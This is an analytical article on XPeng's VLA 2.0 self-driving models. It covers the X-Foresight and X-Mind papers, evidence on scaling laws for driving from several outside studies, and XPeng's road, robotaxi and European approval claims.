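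| Training | GPUs | Collision rate (%) | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chunk | 128 | 0.263 | 1.000 | 4.000 |
| 6 chunks | 128 | 0.262 | 0.993 | 3.940 |
| 21 chunks | 128 | 0.245 | 0.948 | 3.952 |
| 6 chunks, trained for longer | 128 | 0.270 | 0.973 | 3.952 |
| 6, then 21 chunks | 128 | 0.238 | 0.931 | 3.875 |
| The same, with wider spacing | 128 | 0.230 | 0.939 | 3.873 |
| The same, with wider spacing and sampling | 128 | 0.216 | 0.926 | 3.845 |
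| Full-scale baseline | 1,024 | 0.228 | 0.944 | 3.830 |
| Full-scale X-Foresight | 1,024 | 0.191 | 0.858 | 3.654 |

At full scale, X-Foresight's collision rate was 16% lower than the baseline's. Its average sideways error fell by 6.4%, from 16.8 to 15.7 cm, and its error along the road by 3.6%, from 1.14 to 1.10 metres. Comfort and efficiency barely changed. In the smaller runs, simply increasing the number of training chunks from one to 21 made comfort about 4% worse. With wider spacing and sampling, a model trained on 128 GPUs had a lower collision rate than the baseline trained on 1,024, though its total score was slightly worse.

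Longer training alone did not reduce collisions, so it cannot explain the gain. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from predicting images. The first three models trained for the same number of steps, but a step with 21 chunks also includes more driving decisions to learn from. None of the smaller experiments removes the camera loss while keeping everything else the same, and Li and colleagues say little about the full-scale baseline beyond calling it reactive. Controlled comparisons with and without future prediction are rare throughout the field, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey that also covers other kinds of robot.

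In one of the team's examples, a car approaches a red light at a junction at night. The baseline plans to stop, but X-Foresight plans to drive on without braking, as the human driver did, because the light will turn green before the car arrives. The model may have picked up a real clue, such as a countdown display. But the example is less reassuring than intended, because an error measure based on the human path scores this plan better than the cautious one even if the driver was only guessing.

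The camera tokens alone produce blurry pictures because they average over the possible futures. A separate renderer, adapted from X-World, selects one possible future and renders it sharply. The planning tests did not need the renderer because each model made only one forward pass. X-Foresight's advantage in those tests therefore came from what the network learned during training, not from simulating the future before each decision.

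### X-Mind, or sketching before planning

Unlike X-Foresight, which produces its action and forecast together, *X-Mind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first predicts a simple top-down sketch of the next 12 frames and then plans from it. The sketch shows road users as rectangles, along with lane markings, traffic lights, the planned route and a bar comparing the car's speed with the limit. A compression network reduces all 12 frames to 96 tokens, or eight per frame. The planner then works out the acceleration and rate of turn that fit the predicted scene.

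X-Mind generates the sketch by denoising, which normally means running a network several times. Zhao and colleagues divide the layers of their language model into five blocks and make each block perform one step, so the sketch is ready after a single pass. Block k estimates a velocity v_k, the direction from noise to the finished sketch, and the model updates the sketch z:

z_{k+1} = z_k + (t_{k+1} − t_k) · v_k

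The times t are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, so the early steps are smaller than the later ones. A single number in the sketch might start as noise at −1 and need to end at 3. If every block correctly estimates the velocity as 4, the first step adds 0.1 × 4 and gives −0.6. The remaining steps give −0.2, 0.6, 1.8 and 3. In practice the estimates vary from block to block, and later blocks can correct earlier mistakes.

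The team trained its models on an eighth of the X-Foresight dataset and compared several things a model could predict before planning. Times are relative to those of the model that predicts nothing extra.

| Extra prediction | Tokens | Time | Sideways error (m) | Error along the road (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 0.240 | 1.298 |
| Future image features | 3,584 | 22.0 | 0.200 | 1.246 |
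| 3D reconstruction | 3,072 | 19.0 | 0.196 | 1.225 |
| Sketch of the present | – | – | 0.187 | 1.213 |
| Sketch of one future frame | – | – | 0.184 | 1.212 |
| Sketch of 12 future frames | 96 | 1.1 | 0.177 | 1.185 |

The sketch gives the best plans and takes only 10% more time. Sketching the present alone delivers 84% of the improvement in sideways error and 75% of the improvement along the road. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from teaching the model to pick out lanes, lights and road users, with forecasting adding a smaller amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude instead that the benefit comes fundamentally from predicting the future. Teaching the model this way requires labelled sketches, which the team admits could make it hard to scale up. Relying on labels is also a step back from VLA 2.0's promise of learning from unlabelled video.

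XPENG (2026) says the sketch makes the logic behind the model's decisions visible. It does let engineers spot some mistakes, such as when a cyclist in the camera image is missing from the sketch. But the planner can also use the camera input, so a correct sketch does not prove that the car acted because of it.

One of the team's experiments suggests that the plan depends fairly weakly on the sketch. A version that denoised the sketch in one step produced much worse images, with an FID (a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones) of 67.3 instead of 9.6, but its path errors were only about 1% higher. A better test would be to erase the cyclist from the sketch and see whether the plan changes, but Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test.

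### Does VLA 2.0 predict, or only react?

XPeng's descriptions of VLA 2.0 are hard to reconcile. In November 2025, the company called it both a world model and an action model. In May 2026, Li and colleagues named VLA 2.0 as an example of VLA design in the car industry, and in the next sentence called the prevailing designs "fundamentally reactive". They made no exception for VLA 2.0, though they did not explicitly apply the criticism to it.

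Li and colleagues call a model "reactive" if it cannot simulate future states before acting. The distinction is partly one of degree, because any model that plans a path around a cyclist has to make some guess about where the cyclist will be.

The timing of X-Foresight is also confusing. In June 2026 XPENG described it as "fully integrated" into VLA 2.0's architecture, but 凤凰网科技 reported from the August event that X-Foresight was going into cars for the first time. Both can be true if XPENG was describing a version still in development in June. In that case, the cars that received VLA 2.0 from March onwards did not have X-Foresight until the September update.

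It is unclear how much of the published system those cars run. According to 闫, the in-car version uses the position, speed and movement of other road users to predict their behaviour over the next six seconds, which sounds more like forecasting paths than generating video. In the paper, generating six seconds of video took six passes through the model, and the renderer produced new images after each pass. X-World 1.6, a relative of that renderer, typically takes almost nine seconds to return one set of images in XPeng's shared data-centre service, so a car is very unlikely to generate such video while driving. The published collision rate fell by 16%, whereas 闫 reports a 20-fold improvement in overall safety from the new version's forecasting, larger size and faster response. XPeng has not explained the measure behind the 20-fold figure.

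X-World and X-Cache run in the data centre. X-Mind was still a research project in June, when 凤凰网科技's *小鹏世界模型进化出预测未来能力* (2026) described its integration into VLA 2.0 as a future step. XPeng does not appear to have announced its release in cars since then. The X-Mind paper gives only relative timings, and none for the Turing chip.

Neither X-Foresight nor X-Mind, as published, forecasts the results of several possible actions and then chooses between them. Both learn from recordings that show only the action the human driver took in each situation. X-World can generate a different future for each action, but it runs only in the data centre. The August version of VLA 2.0 proposes several paths, but XPeng has not said that the car predicts how other road users would respond to each.

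## Is there a scaling law for driving, and do XPeng's larger models drive better?

XPeng's case for a 72-billion-parameter teacher rests on the belief that driving obeys a scaling law, a formula that predicts how far a model's error will fall as the model and its training data grow. Researchers usually write it as:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. The constants come from fitting the formula to experimental results. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, for instance because nobody can be sure whether the driver ahead is about to turn.

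The exponents determine how much extra size reduces the error. If a is 0.1, going from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters cuts the model-size term, A/N^a, by 21%, because (7/72)^0.1 is about 0.79. If a is 0.3, the same step halves it. The total error falls by a smaller percentage because the other two terms stay the same. If the model-size term made up a fifth of the error, cutting it by 21% would reduce the total by only about 4%.

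A scaling law is a stronger claim than saying that larger models performed better. To establish one, a team has to train models of several sizes, score them all on a stated metric, fit a curve to the scores, and show that the curve predicts the result of a larger run. A reliable prediction lets a company judge whether a larger model is worth the money before training it.

### What XPeng has claimed

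In April 2025 Liu said that XPeng had seen a clear scaling effect in models with 1, 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. He said that capability rose with model size and, at a fixed size, with the amount of training data. 青山 reports no curve, exponent or measure of capability. Four sizes would barely be enough to test a scaling law, because fitting the constants E, A and a takes three results and leaves only one to check the fit. Training of the largest model had also only just begun.

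XPeng also said it was the first to verify that the scaling law keeps working in driving. But Zheng, Yang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Li Auto, had published a fitted curve for driving data four months earlier in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024). XPeng may have been the first to verify it with models this large.

In June 2026, XPENG quoted He Xiaopeng as saying that the successful launch of the first VLA 2.0 had validated the gains from more data and more parameters. A product launch is weak evidence for this. VLA 2.0 also dropped the language step and changed the architecture, and either change could explain an improvement over the previous software.

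The X-Foresight paper contains a partial comparison, in which the full-scale baseline had a lower collision rate than the simplest of the smaller runs. This is encouraging, but two data points are not enough to establish a scaling law.

### How much data, and of what kind

XPeng had 20 million clips for training its cloud model in April 2025 and planned to reach 200 million that year. It put the training data for VLA 2.0 at nearly 100 million in November and at "hundreds of millions" in June 2026. If these figures count the same thing, XPeng was about halfway to its target in November and may have reached it by June. In August 2026, 闫 reported that the data throughput of a single training run had grown tenfold in six months.

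The company compares these clips with 65,000 years of driving, which gives a rough idea of what it counts as an extreme situation. The 100 million clips work out at one every 5.7 hours if the driving is non-stop, or one every 14 minutes of driving if it is an hour a day. Many of these "extreme" scenes must therefore be fairly ordinary difficulties, such as a car cutting in.

The choice of clips can matter more than their number. Zheng and colleagues picked two types of manoeuvre around side roads that their model handled badly. When they doubled the examples of each while keeping the training set the same size, path errors in those situations fell by 9.7% to 16.9%. Quadrupling the examples cut the errors by 22.8% to 32.9%. Their fitted curve, in which error is proportional to D^−0.188 for a dataset of size D, implies that doubling the entire dataset would cut the average error by about 12%.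 That would take millions of extra examples, while the targeted changes needed only hundreds or thousands.

### What outside studies have found

Several teams have published the details that XPeng's announcements lack. The most thorough study is *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, which varied model size, data and computation together. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu et al., 2025), from NVIDIA, used camera images. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang et al., 2025) tested VLA models with and without image prediction. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim et al., 2026) also examined what its models had learned internally.

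| Study | Input | Range tested | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Lanes, traffic lights and tracked road users | 0.9 to 118 million parameters; a dataset of 447,000 hours | Failures kept falling |
| Naumann and colleagues | Cameras | 18 and 32 million parameters; 16 to 8,192 hours | No gain after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | Cameras and lidar | 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations, or up to 30,000 hours | Safety gains slowed after 200,000 demonstrations |
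| Li and colleagues | Front camera | 50 million to 8 billion parameters; 70,000 to 70 million frames | Not tested |
| Jeon and colleagues | Map and tracked road users | Up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes | Levelled off near 20,000 scenes when copying humans |

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models on seven computing budgets and looked for the best balance of model size and training data at each. The lowest error at each budget fell as a power law of computation, with signs that it was approaching a floor. With ten times the computation, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and was trained on 2.8 times as many examples. This is good evidence of a scaling law for predicting how road users move, at least over the range tested.

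Waymo's results also raise the question of whether XPeng's model is too large for its training budget. For the same budget, the best driving model had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. At that ratio, a budget that suits a 72-billion-parameter language model would suit a driving model of about 1.4 billion. The ratio may well be different for XPeng, though, because Waymo's models were given a list of road users and their positions. XPeng's models have to work these out from pixels, which probably takes more parameters.

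Naumann and colleagues fitted curves to results from datasets of up to 2,048 hours, then tested whether the curves could predict how much data was needed to match the errors they had measured at 4,096 and 8,192 hours. The estimates were 2,593 and 4,793 hours, so a company relying on them would have collected only about 60% of the data it needed. For turns, the estimate for the larger dataset was 2,789 hours, about a third of the actual amount.

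The team estimated that, starting from 8,192 hours of data, cutting the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and cutting it by 5% would take 273,000. A larger model, with 32 million parameters instead of 18 million, reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data. This supports XPeng's view that model size and data should grow together, though both models were tiny by the company's standards.

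NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a similar flattening in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, whose path error fell only from 0.880 metres with 500,000 video segments to 0.874 metres with two million. However, the team kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model made fewer passes over the larger dataset and might have improved more with longer training.

The training target also affects how much a model gains from extra data. Li and colleagues increased their dataset a hundredfold, from 700,000 to 70 million frames. One VLA model's path error fell by 4%, from 1.54 to 1.48 metres, when it was trained only on actions, and by 34%, from 1.60 to 1.06 metres, when it was also trained to predict images. That is encouraging for X-Foresight, which adds a similar task. But a second VLA model, which encodes images differently, improved by 22% when trained only on actions, so the gain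 from extra data is not always small without image prediction.

### Do the gains survive when the model drives?

Most of these results are open-loop, but in a closed-loop test, small errors can build up. A car that drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb has a view that is rare in recordings of careful human driving, so its next decision may be worse.

Naumann and colleagues ran their models on two simulated motorway routes with little traffic and measured how far the car travelled before it left the drivable area. The distance grew with the training data up to 256 hours, then stuck at around one kilometre, even though open-loop errors kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Neither altering the training images nor enlarging the planning layers helped. Zheng and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in 100 reconstructed scenes. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with more data, while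 gains in safety and comfort slowed. (They warned that their open-loop and closed-loop tests did not fully match.)

Waymo's results are more favourable to scaling. Baniodeh and colleagues let each model drive in 30-second simulations, where some other road users could react to it. They counted a run as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. The number of failures fell as a power law with increasing training compute.

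Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed this link because they compared models with different designs. That can't be the whole explanation, since Naumann and colleagues also kept their basic design fixed and their results still plateaued. The difference in inputs may matter more. Waymo's models received everyone's positions over the past five seconds, while NVIDIA's received camera images from a single moment. In the closed-loop test, those images came from a simulator that looked different from the real roads in the training data.

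How a model learns also matters. Jeon and colleagues trained one model to copy human drivers and another by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The copying model stopped improving at about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours of driving, while the reinforcement learning model achieved a much lower collision rate with no more than 10,000 scenes. XPeng wants its models to practise in simulation as well as learn from clips for a similar reason.

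Jeon and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict, from the models' internal signals, where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. With more data, the models became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but before near-collisions they often detected the dangerous vehicle too late. The models also drove worse when the team removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier. A model can therefore score better on average and still handle the situations that cause crashes poorly.

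### Is size the right thing to scale?

The 36Kr article in KrASIA that put spatial perception ahead of language reasoning also argued that model size alone does not determine how well a system drives. It cited strong systems from the suppliers Horizon Robotics and Momenta that learn to drive end to end without a very large model. It also said rivals had caught up with or overtaken some carmakers that promote their AI heavily, but it gave no names.

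One result in *DriveVLA-W0* supports the objection. The paper compares two versions of TransFuser, a driving model without a language component. After training on 70 million frames, the seven-billion-parameter version had a 3% lower path error than the 50-million-parameter version but a 14% higher collision rate. The two versions used different image encoders, so size may not be the only cause. Naumann and colleagues provide evidence against the objection, since their larger model needed far less data.

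The design of VLA 2.0, which XPeng announced soon after the article, addresses the objection's complaint about language. The model uses no computing power to write out its reasoning, and X-Foresight trains it to predict how a scene will look, which is a spatial task. But the design doesn't show that a larger model perceives the road better than a smaller one given the same data and training.

XPeng's cars run models distilled from the cloud model, so even a proven scaling law for the cloud model would not show how well the cars drive. A distilled model is limited by its own size and may not be able to reproduce everything a better cloud model does. The gap between the two is likely to be widest in older cars. XPeng planned to start sending the distilled Lite version to cars with two Orin-X chips in December 2026, according to IT之家's *小鹏第二代VLA Lite蒸馏版12月开启双Orin-X车型首批推送* (2026).

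### XPeng's figures from the road

The most direct evidence would be crash rates for successive versions of the software on similar roads. XPeng's headline figures measure other things.

In June 2026 XPeng said that assisted driving accounted for more than 50% of mileage within a month of VLA 2.0's rollout. This shows that drivers were willing to use the system, which is some evidence in its favour because people tend to switch off software that frightens them. But a few long motorway trips can raise the share without any improvement in city driving. The figure also doesn't include how often drivers had to intervene.

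XPeng's claim about narrow roads comes closer to measuring driving ability. In November 2025, before the public release, the company said that the average distance between takeovers on complex narrow roads had increased 13-fold. This is hard to interpret without the starting distance. If drivers had been taking over every 200 metres, they would now do so every 2.6 kilometres, a large improvement but still frequent. Takeovers also depend on the driver, since nervous drivers intervene sooner than patient ones.

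XPeng's boldest claim is an unexplained 20-fold improvement in safety, which 闫 reported in an article marked as possible company publicity. It cannot rest on customers' crash records, because XPeng made it almost four weeks before fully releasing the new version. It presumably comes from internal tests or simulation. Proving a 20-fold fall in crashes would take far more driving. If the old version crashed once every million kilometres, the new one would have to cover about 60 million kilometres without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its crash rate was no more than a twentieth of the old one.

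XPeng has one comparison with outsiders. In November 2026, 机器之心 reported that the company's new model for several kinds of machine had topped a Waymo driving leaderboard. This is better evidence of technical quality than a comparison with XPeng's own older software. But it is unclear from the score how much of the advantage came from the model's size, and customers' cars were running a different model.

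### Robotaxis in Guangzhou and approval in Europe

Robotaxis are a harder test of VLA 2.0, because the passenger isn't expected to supervise. XPeng began internal trials in Guangzhou in July 2026, with He as the first customer. By late August the company had permission to test there without a safety driver at the wheel, using remote supervision. Monika (2026) reported in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* that on October 26 XPeng announced a permit for L4 demonstration services across the whole city. 郑 (2026) reported in *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质* that access would initially be by invitation code.

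On November 25 XPeng began offering passengers rides with nobody in the driver's seat, according to IT之家's *小鹏Robotaxi开启主驾无人载客体验，已获批L4级示范运营资质* (2026). These appear to be trial rides. A day later, 爱范儿's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026) described driverless demonstration services as a plan for the end of the year, in some areas only. The rides may also have had a staff member elsewhere in the car or an operator who could take over remotely. In August He Xiaopeng said XPeng had built a platform for remote takeovers and aimed to carry passengers without safety staff in 2027.

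The trials are too small to say much about safety. In August XPeng reported more than 2,000 completed test orders, and 郑 gave the same figure in late October. If the trips averaged 10 kilometres, the cars had covered about 20,000 kilometres with passengers. Even if there were no serious incidents over that distance, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once every 6,700 kilometres. The robotaxis have 3,000 TOPS of computing power, against 2,250 in XPeng's Ultra cars, so good results might not apply to customers' cars.

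In August 2026, XPeng was still waiting for approval in Europe. It planned to get approval and deliver VLA 2.0 to customers there in the first half of 2027. The company had finished acceptance tests in Germany and said the system drove almost as well there as in China, with hardly any extra local training data. If so, the model has learned something more general than the habits of Chinese traffic, and XPeng hopes for this kind of generalization as one of the main benefits of scale. 闫 gives no takeover rate or test distance for either country.
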